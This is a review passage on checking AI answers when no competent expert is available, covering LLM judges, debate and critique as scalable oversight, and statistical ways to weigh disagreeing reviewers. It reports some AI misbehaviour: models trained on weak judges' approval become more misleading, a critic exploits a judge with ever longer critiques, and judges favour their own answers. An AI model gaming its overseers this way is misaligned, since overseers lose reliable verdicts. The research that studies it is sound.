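Developers train many language models on ratings from ordinary users, so an AI judge might have learned lay people's taste instead of experts'. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, using models that are now very old. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. In each field, ten experts (dietitians or clinical psychologists), ten lay people and GPT-4 picked the better answer to each question.

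| GPT-4's agreement with | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people, when told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |
| Experts | 64% | 60% |
| Experts, when told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |

The experts agreed with one another 75% of the time on diet and 72% on mental health. GPT-4 agreed with them less often, even when told to act as an expert. That instruction raised its agreement with the experts by four points and lowered its agreement with lay people by the same amount.

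The written reasons help explain the gap. Experts often rejected an answer because it was wrong or could do harm. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it gave the person a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 tended to miss such problems and to repeat details from the answers. It also treated longer explanations as clearer, whereas the experts often preferred short ones that a client could follow. However, the physicians who compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models leaned towards longer answers.

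The study is suggestive, but Szymanski and colleagues don't report how often the lay people agreed with one another. If nearly all of them preferred the same answer each time, perhaps the more detailed one, they would be easier to match than experts who disagreed among themselves, and this would account for part of GPT-4's 80% agreement with them. With only 25 questions per field, a few unusual ones could also have a large effect. Training on lay ratings is a plausible explanation, but this experiment did not test it.

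In more recent work, AI judges can still disagree widely with experts, as in the Swiss hospital study, or agree closely with them, as in Buckley's study. Neither study included lay raters, so we can't tell whether the judges that disagreed with experts would have agreed with lay raters instead.

### Too lenient or too severe

GPT-4o marked the Polish legal exam far too generously. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* found that newer models also tended to judge too generously, though less so. Its author, a physician, took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message, which often removed information a doctor would need. Four AI models then replied to the shortened conversations. A good reply admitted that something was missing, asked about it or avoided firm conclusions. Four AI judges, one from each model's developer, decided whether each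 reply had done so. Two independent clinicians and the author also judged a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Judge | Replies judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Author | 54% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four AI judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. Compared with the other clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient, and Grok was slightly stricter. The two clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47 with each other, so the AI judges can look dangerously permissive or roughly right, depending on which clinician the reader trusts. The study had too few replies (50) and too few raters to determine which view is correct.

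The deletions were also crude. Of the 33 different messages in the sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 7 were requests for rewriting or paperwork, where a doctor might see no need for caution. These problems don't seem to explain the leniency, though. When the author looked only at medical questions that had lost important information, the gap between the AI judges and the majority of the three human raters grew from 21 points to 29. The author chose those questions personally, so this result deserves some caution.

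Buckley's judges, by contrast, were often too strict. On the published puzzles, all three leading models gave lower marks than the physicians did. This may be because the tasks differ. An AI judge with a detailed rubric may withhold a point when the wording doesn't quite fit, where a physician would give the benefit of the doubt. Recognizing that a confident reply should have been cautious requires noticing that something is missing, and AI judges may be worse at that. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that AI judges are lenient.

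### Judges that rarely say they don't know

Human reviewers can say when they lack the expertise to judge an answer, so the clinic knows to ask someone else. Physicians in the German study could decline to mark an answer for this reason. The typical physician declined to mark 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, although some declined far more often than others.

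The AI judges could also decline to mark an answer, but they rarely did. Seven of the nine declined for at most 0.51% of the 19,000 answers, and the two that agreed most closely with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never declined. The two smallest models declined most often, 4.2% and 6.4% of the time, but one of them declined slightly less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

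There are innocent explanations for a judge not declining to mark an answer. Every judge saw a reference answer, and the instructions allowed them to decline only for lack of expertise. A model that knows a little about every specialty might reasonably think it never lacks expertise. But even the best judge disagreed with the physicians' majority on about one answer in eight, and it gave no warning on any of them. Philipp and colleagues ran the models with little or no reasoning before each verdict. They also didn't test whether the answers that judges declined to mark were the ones they would have got wrong, which matters because a judge that declined at random would be no more useful than one that never declined.

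### Panels of AI judges

A panel of judges may do better than a single judge if its members make different mistakes, but AI judges often make the same ones, as Kohli's nine models did. In medicine, the evidence on whether panels help is mixed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* is fairly optimistic about panels of models. Panels had some of the highest agreement rates it found, including 96% for four models scoring questions based on medical guidelines and 90% for three models judging advice on lung cancer. It also describes work by Williams and colleagues that gave more weight to judges that agreed more closely with human annotators. But the high rates come from different tasks, both with well-defined questions on which a single judge might have done just as well.

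Studies that compared a panel with its own members on the same answers found little benefit from using the panel. Philipp and colleagues tried every panel of three, five or seven models they could form from their seven better judges. The best panel had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even this comparison should have favored the panel, because they chose it using the same 200 questions on which they measured its kappa.

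In Buckley's study, the average of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 agreed with physicians on 44% of the diagnostic reasoning answers, while Gemini alone agreed on 68%. Claude and GPT-5 were much too severe, so including them in the average reduced agreement. Correcting each judge's severity before averaging would have helped.

The missing-information study suggests that the voting rule may matter more than the number of judges. When two approvals out of four were enough, the panel accepted 16 replies that the stricter clinician had rejected. When all four judges had to approve, it accepted 8 such replies, and its agreement with that clinician rose from a kappa of 0.30 to 0.56. Grok alone did about as well (0.55). Requiring unanimity barely changed agreement with the more lenient clinician (0.35 to 0.38), because the panel then rejected more replies that this clinician had accepted.

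The four AI judges unanimously approved 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. Split votes were more informative, since the stricter clinician accepted only 2 replies out of 10 when two or three of the judges approved. A clinic could use split votes to choose which answers to send to its nephrologist, but it would also need to send some of the unanimously approved ones.

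### Whether AI judges favour their own answers

GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers when it judged the OpenEvidence comparison. Other studies disagree about how common this is.

In the German study, four of the five models that judged their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers 4 points less favourably. Models also tended to favour answers from closely related models, doing so in five of six comparisons. On four of their tasks, Buckley and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude mark one another's answers and found no systematic self-preference.

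The studies may disagree partly because they measured favouritism differently. A lenient judge will rate its own answers higher than other judges do, but it will rate everyone else's higher too. The German comparison looked only at how judges treated a model's own answers, so it can't separate favouritism from leniency. In the missing-information study, which did separate them, GPT-5.5 approved its own replies 16 points more often than the other three judges approved them. Adjusting for its leniency towards the other models' replies reduced the gap to 11 points.

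| Model | Own judge minus other judges | After allowing for leniency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +16 | +11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5 | +11 |
| Grok 4.3 | −5 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2 | −2 |

Gemini's preference for itself was partly hidden because it was a strict judge overall. Grok seemed harsh on itself only because it was harsh overall. The tendency of models to favor themselves was barely statistically significant across all four models together, and it was not significant for GPT-5.5 on its own.

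An effect of this size can still change a ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, which put it second of the four models. The other three judges put the figure at 30%, which moved it to third, close to the bottom.

The task probably matters as well. Buckley's rubrics list specific things to look for, which leaves a judge less room for taste than a question about whether a reply was suitably cautious. The German questions were more clear-cut, but a model that has learned a false fact will give the false answer and may then mark it correct, as Claude Haiku seems to have done with its own factual answers. In the results, this looks like a model favoring its own work, but the cause is the false fact, and a different model that had learned it would make the same mistake.

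Using a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution and costs nothing, but it doesn't make the judge a good one. The Swiss researchers chose Qwen because it had written none of the discharge notes, and it still agreed with physicians only about as often as random guessing would. Most studies don't check whether their judge favours its own answers. Of the 49 that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, only two did, and 27 relied entirely on judges from OpenAI's GPT family.

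## Whether debate and critique help weak judges

The AI judges in the previous section graded answers in place of an expert. A strong model can instead help a weaker judge decide, by explaining an answer, arguing against it or pointing out mistakes. But the helper may also be wrong, and may even be the system under review.

### Sandwiching

To test whether such help works, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer but somebody else can. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching, taken from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model sits between non-experts, who know less than it does, and experts, who are more reliable. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts score the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with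 no clinical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the experts and participants could only chat with the model. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. People who used the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. The results cover 100 questions per task and only four people per group, after the researchers excluded one participant from each group who had beaten the model without help.

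People can beat a model in this way without judging its answers. Someone who knows 40% of the answers on a four-option exam and guesses the rest would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% on average. The model scores 65%. If the person answers the familiar questions and copies the model on the others, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that something like this happened. They reanalysed the exam data and found that people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations, but the pattern doesn't suggest that the gains came from cross-examining the model. The strategy stops working once the model can answer every question the person can.

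### Consultancy, debate and critique

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge may ask the model questions. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. A critic looks for flaws in an answer and doesn't have to defend a rival one.

Consultancy is the usual situation outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, and the comparison fits the lay people whom a written explanation persuaded to misjudge a mole. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 on the grounds that lying should be harder than refuting a lie. If one model misstates a drug dose, its opponent has a reason to point this out. But the judge still has to recognise which side has the better argument, and a family doctor reading two fluent accounts of a kidney biopsy may not be able to.

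Most experiments make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant is then right 50% of the time, so consultancy is easy to beat. With a real system that is right 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. Some researchers therefore use open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chooses.

### Experiments with a hidden text

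In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people in every role, including members of a university debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story, and a judge who couldn't see it chose between two answers to a question about it. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the judge knew were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When the language model GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

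The judges' mistakes give some reason to expect debate to improve as debaters do. In 46% of the errors after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the errors after human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, and this would happen more often with a better consultant. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested this with AI debaters on the same kind of hidden text. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants made them less accurate.

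Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. On tasks with no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate also had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its side, although it helped when the model under review was wrong.

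Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient but imprecise way to imitate a gap in expertise. Michael and colleagues chose questions that everyone with unlimited time to read the story had answered correctly, so their judges had the necessary skill and lacked only the document. Once a debater quoted the right sentence, the judge could understand it. Judges in these experiments are more like a nephrologist who hasn't seen the patient's notes than a family doctor, who may have the entire biopsy report and still not know which finding matters. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to hidden-text experiments in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*.

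### Debate when the judge sees everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests and exact solutions determined whether an answer was correct.

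A strong model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it, with neither role assigned a side to defend. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also saw the answer alone, or the answer with the proposer's defence but no critic (open consultancy). The last two columns show the change in the judge's macro-F1, in points out of 100.

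| Task | Proposer and critic (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Debate compared with consultancy | One critique compared with answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | −1.6 |
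| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains for the top three pairs are statistically significant, and the changes for the other two are not. The gap in solving ability between model and judge doesn't explain this difference. The larger Qwen model and gpt-oss-120B each scored about 9 points higher than their judges at solving the problems, but of those two judges, only the Qwen judge benefited.

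Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairs. The critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone in the pairs where debate helped, but not in the others. The judges also behaved differently. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the answer for itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, tending to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The critic's lack of advantage and the drop in checking occurred in the same two pairs, so the study can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

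When debate helped, it mainly helped judges avoid accepting wrong answers. Compared with consultancy, it lowered the share of wrong answers they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct answers. The critic could give the judge something specific to test, such as an input that would make the program fail.

The advantage shrank when the researchers replaced the Qwen judge with a stronger one. The table shows macro-F1 on the same programming problems.

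| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Answer and defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points with the weaker judge to 3.3 with the stronger one, because the stronger judge needed the critic less. Some of the original lead came from the judge's instructions, which made the weaker judge so sceptical that it rejected good answers when it had no critic to consult. With simpler instructions, the lead was 7.3 points for the weaker judge and 1.9 for the stronger one, though the 1.9-point lead could be due to chance.

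A single critique worked as well as a full debate, so a clinic could skip the rebuttals. But where debate helped, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic, which means they gained little beyond the critic's ability to spot errors. When critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers, and a critic with the same knowledge gaps as the proposer will pass those errors on to the judge.

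Code and puzzles also suit this method because a judge can check an objection by working through an example. If a critic objects that a dose is too high for a patient's kidney function, the family doctor can look it up. The doctor would find it much harder to check an objection that the biopsy pattern suggests a different disease. Elasky and colleagues did not test questions like that.

A faulty reference standard can make debate look harmful. In the team's earlier experiments on other programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The team later found at least one flaw in 57% of the tasks. One task described a date range that would normally be read as ten days, but its test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's decision to accept them was scored as a mistake.

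### Weak critics and critics in training

A judge who can't grade an answer may still be able to improve it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticised a strong model's answer and the strong model then revised it. The critic could suggest that a condition was missing or that a special case needed checking without knowing the solution.

The strong model solved 71.7% of 60 competition mathematics problems at the first attempt and 75.0%, or two more problems, after a critique from a model that could solve only 40.0% itself. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions. In this comparison, the strong model never revised its answers without a critique, so a second attempt might explain some of the gain.

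Bad critiques removed the benefit. When the strong model made 16 attempts at each science question, at least one attempt was right for 83.8% of questions without critiques and 90.4% with them. The figure fell to 83.3% when the researchers reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. Jin and colleagues trained the strong model only on critiques that led to a correct revision, and identifying those requires an answer key. The family doctor could still help by asking whether the AI system had considered the patient's other drugs, but someone would have to decide whether to accept the revised answer.

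Critics may be more valuable while a model is learning. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on weak judges' approval can make it more misleading without making it much more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem when they trained a Gemini model on mathematics by rewarding it for convincing a weaker AI judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. When they also trained the model to criticise solutions and showed the judge each critique, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the rewards came from an answer key.

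The lack of a later decline matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the method worked only when critiques had a length limit, and the researchers tested limits of up to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge, which favoured long arguments, by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time.

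### Letting the models settle their disagreement

Jiang and colleagues asked two models that had given different answers to work together instead of competing. In each round, the models identified the point their disagreement depended on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model then gave the final verdict. The 620 questions came from very hard exams, and the researchers kept only those that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly.

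| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| The collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Debate did no better here than choosing between the two models' answers at random, which would give 50%. The collaborative method did better, but the judge contributed almost nothing to it. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore measures how often the two models agreed on the correct answer. Always siding with the better model in each pair would have given 64.6%, although a judge might not know which model was better.

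Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest. The method also removes the warning that disagreement provides. The family doctor knows to be careful when the clinic's two AI systems disagree about a drug, but sees only agreement if they have persuaded each other to choose the wrong one.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, without hiding any text from them. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued either as a single consultant or as both debaters. Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

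This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. With around 100 people in each condition, the final gap of 9 points between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. Judges were right more often when they were confident. About a quarter of verdicts had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were right. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

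Few experiments have tested these methods on real medical or legal questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy, but these were disputed public claims rather than clinical decisions. One of the exam collections that Jiang and colleagues used draws partly on medical and legal tests, but they don't report results for those subjects separately.

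Recchia and colleagues studied the problem most similar to the clinic's. Their questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. Participants knew that the AI was usually right but sometimes wrong.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a chatbot. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Half had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. The arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but people who read them did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, where a reviewer most needs to catch errors. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

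In 72 cases, people correctly answered a question that the model had got wrong in the researchers' earlier tests. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so people didn't have to overrule it. In 40 others, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together by questioning the model in different ways, or both. These methods may not work for long, since a questioner can't find contradictions in a false account that is consistent.

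### Confirmation bias

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers more time and better tools. Each person answered 48 questions, read GPT-4's answer to each one and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. A separate group of ten people used only web search.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% |
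| People with GPT-4's answer and web search | 74% |
| People who also had its research questions | 73% |
| People with web search only | 73% |

After hours of research, people were no more accurate than the AI they were checking. The research questions didn't help either, perhaps because, according to experts, only about 40% of them were likely to be useful to a non-expert. Two people in the small group without AI scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 others, though two others in that group did very badly.

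Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This held in a later batch of participants who earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A person who has read that a contract is void may count every page about void contracts as support. Another possible explanation is that wrong answers to hard questions are often plausible, and a search may turn up misleading support for them whatever the reader believed beforehand. Either way, the family doctor's growing confidence after a search doesn't prove that the AI was right.

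### Larger gaps in ability

Debate and critique may work least well when a system knows much more than its judge, which is the situation they are meant for. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Oversight succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew, although debate held up best.

This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding that gains were largest when the critic was much better than the judge, because a weak judge can gain the most from help and still be wrong more often than a strong one. In the debate contests, success depended mainly on the judge's general ability, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may have done better because they knew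 more of the answers. If the clinic used a better AI system for harder kidney cases, the family doctor's knowledge would cover less of each case, even if the system argued no more persuasively than before.

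## Choosing a judge when no reviewer is fully competent

Debate and critique help least on questions far beyond the judge's knowledge, which are the questions that most need checking. Suppose a clinic can't reach a nephrologist. Its AI system has answered a question about a rare kidney disease, and the family doctor, the pharmacist and an AI judge disagree about whether the answer is right. Nobody at the clinic could work out the answer alone, but somebody has to decide whose verdict to follow.

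### What a novice can learn about an expert

Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts side with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice choosing between two experts can start with their arguments, but these rest mostly on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't check. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman admits that this inference is delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The inference is even weaker for AI systems, since Wen and colleagues found that training on weak judges' approval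 can make wrong answers more convincing.

A different problem with counting experts is that they may not judge independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The expert's endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. A second endorsement from an equally good, independent expert would raise it to 94%. But if the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the probability stays at 80%. Goldman compares such experts to a guru's followers, whose agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many of them there are.

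David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* (2006) that this principle is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a follower who chose a leader carefully might add some evidence, because the choice took judgment. Barnett suggests asking whether the agreement was predictable. If a novice could have been certain in advance that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief counts for no more than one opinion. The clinic can apply the same test before it consults another AI model. If everyone expects the new model to repeat the first one's answer, its agreement will add little evidence.

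Credentials are also a kind of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts believe, and they are unreliable if the field's foundations are unsound. Mizrahi argues from studies of expert performance that an expert's say-so does not make a claim significantly more likely to be true. That seems too sweeping for medicine, where specialists' grades of prostate cancer predicted its return somewhat better than general pathologists' grades did. But a credential covers a whole field, and the question may lie at the edge of that field. The doctors in the nephrology trial missed most of the diagnoses, even though most of them were nephrologists.

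Evidence about an expert's interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. But an expert with something to gain may still be right, and if a whole field shares a bias, the novice has no unbiased expert to turn to.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. He argues that novices can use them despite being unable to grade most expert answers themselves, because some answers become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether the repair worked. Experts who pass such tests can then vouch for others, including those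 they have trained. Often, though, the record isn't available, and a juror listening to two expert witnesses can't look for it.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that a novice can reliably reach a better justified judgment by assessing the experts. The doubt is reasonable for a single dispute, where there is usually little evidence. A clinic that has its judges grade hundreds of answers has more evidence, because the pattern of their verdicts contains information about how often each judge is wrong.

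### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each judge's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose three judges, A, B and C, pass or fail the same answers. They err independently, and each is as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p and q:

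agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Now define a judge's skill as 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Doubling the agreement between two judges and subtracting 1 gives the product of their skills. With three judges there are three such products, which is enough to solve for each skill separately:

(skill of A)² = (2 × agreement of A and B − 1) × (2 × agreement of A and C − 1) / (2 × agreement of B and C − 1)

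Three reviewers' accuracies can be estimated from how often they agree, without an answer key, if each question has two possible answers, the reviewers make errors independently, and each is right more than half the time. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If a reviewer's skill is defined as twice their accuracy minus 1, the square of A's skill is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's skill is therefore 0.8, and A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

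On yes-or-no questions, three judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other as often as three with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The verdicts alone can't distinguish a competent panel from one that is reliably wrong, so anyone who estimates accuracy from agreement has to assume that most of the judges are better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's full method also works with more than two verdicts, and it lets a judge be better at spotting correct answers than wrong ones. It has four steps:

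1. Guess the right verdict on each answer, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and calculate how often each judge makes each kind of error.
3. Use those error rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

The third step gives better judges more influence. Suppose A passes an answer that B and C both fail, and correct and wrong answers are equally common. The odds that the answer is correct are 0.9/0.1 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.3/0.7, or about 0.96 to 1, so A's verdict nearly cancels out the other two.

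### When two judges share a mistake

All of this depends on the judges making independent mistakes. Suppose the clinic's family doctor and AI judge both learned an outdated dosing rule, while the pharmacist knows the current one. The rule determines the verdict on 20 of 100 answers. Each judge also makes four unrelated mistakes, and no two of these mistakes fall on the same answer.

| Judge | True accuracy | Average agreement with the other two | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
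|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 76% | 82% | 96% |
| AI judge | 76% | 82% | 96% |
| Pharmacist | 96% | 72% | 74% |

The estimates are almost exactly the reverse of the truth. The family doctor and the AI judge look reliable because they agree with each other, and the pharmacist, who is right about the dose, looks unreliable because she disagrees with them. Adding another judge who had learned the old rule would make the pharmacist look even less reliable.

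The clinic could notice the problem by checking what the disagreements are about. Unrelated mistakes tend to be scattered across topics, but 20 of the 28 answers on which the pharmacist and the family doctor disagree concern the same rule. When one judge's disagreements cluster like this, the clinic should look up the rule before giving that judge less weight.

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) weights each AI judge in proportion to how closely its scores follow those of the rest of the panel. This protects well against judges that are simply broken. The researchers added three such judges to a panel of four: one gave random scores, one always gave the same score, and one scored good answers low. The plain average's correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.238 to 0.126. Agreement weighting gave the broken judges almost no weight and restored the correlation to 0.228.

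When no judges were broken, weighting raised the correlation with the reference scores only from 0.238 to 0.246, and a version of Dawid and Skene's method gave 0.178. The best single judge had a correlation of 0.31, but nobody could have identified that judge without the reference scores. These correlations are all low, perhaps partly because the reference scores measured how closely an answer resembled a model text, which is a poor guide to quality.

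Apartsin and Aperstein ranked 13 models on science and reasoning questions with answer keys. They gave more weight to judges who agreed with the panel and to questions that separated the models. Their ranking correlated at 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.88 for a plain average. Weighting only the questions gave 0.94, so weighting the judges added little.

Like the pharmacist, CoEval failed when errors were shared. Adding six judges that scored at random to four competent ones did no harm. But when five judges with the same systematic error were combined with four competent ones, CoEval gave the five all the weight and reversed the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein recommend choosing judges from different developers so that their errors differ. This is sensible but doesn't guarantee different errors, since Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers and still made many of the same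 mistakes.

### Testing whether an AI judge can replace a person

A clinic with a few human reviewers may want to know whether an AI judge could replace them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) offer a rule for deciding this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three people to have marked the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the AI judge or that person better matches the remaining people.

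Suppose three family doctors and an AI judge each pass or fail 100 answers. With the first doctor left out, the AI judge matches the other two doctors better on 15 answers, the first doctor matches them better on 20, and on 65 there is no difference. Ties count for both sides, so the AI judge does at least as well on 80% of answers and the doctor does at least as well on 85%. The AI judge wins this comparison if the data show, with statistical significance, that:

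AI judge's share > doctor's share − ε

The allowance ε is included because an AI judge is cheaper, so it can be the better choice even if it is slightly worse. The test statistic is the gap between the two shares minus the allowance, divided by the standard error, which is about 0.059 here. With an allowance of 0.1, the statistic is (0.05 − 0.1)/0.059 = −0.8 and the AI judge does not win, but with an allowance of 0.2 it is −2.5 and the AI judge wins.

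The test repeats this for each doctor and corrects for making several comparisons. The AI judge passes if it wins against at least half of the doctors. Closed models such as GPT-4o, now old, passed on eight of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried.

The choice of allowance can decide the result, so the clinic should set it before looking at the data. The test also measures the AI judge against the other reviewers' verdicts. If all three doctors use the outdated dosing rule, an AI judge that also uses it has an advantage over one that uses the current rule. Passing therefore shows that the AI judge is a fair substitute for another such doctor, which is useful only if the doctors were good enough.

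### Measuring consistency

A judge can also be tested alone. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index based on a ratio that the statistician William Cochran had suggested in 1943. The judge scores several different cases, each more than once, without knowing which are repeats:

index = variation between different cases / variation between repeated scores for the same case

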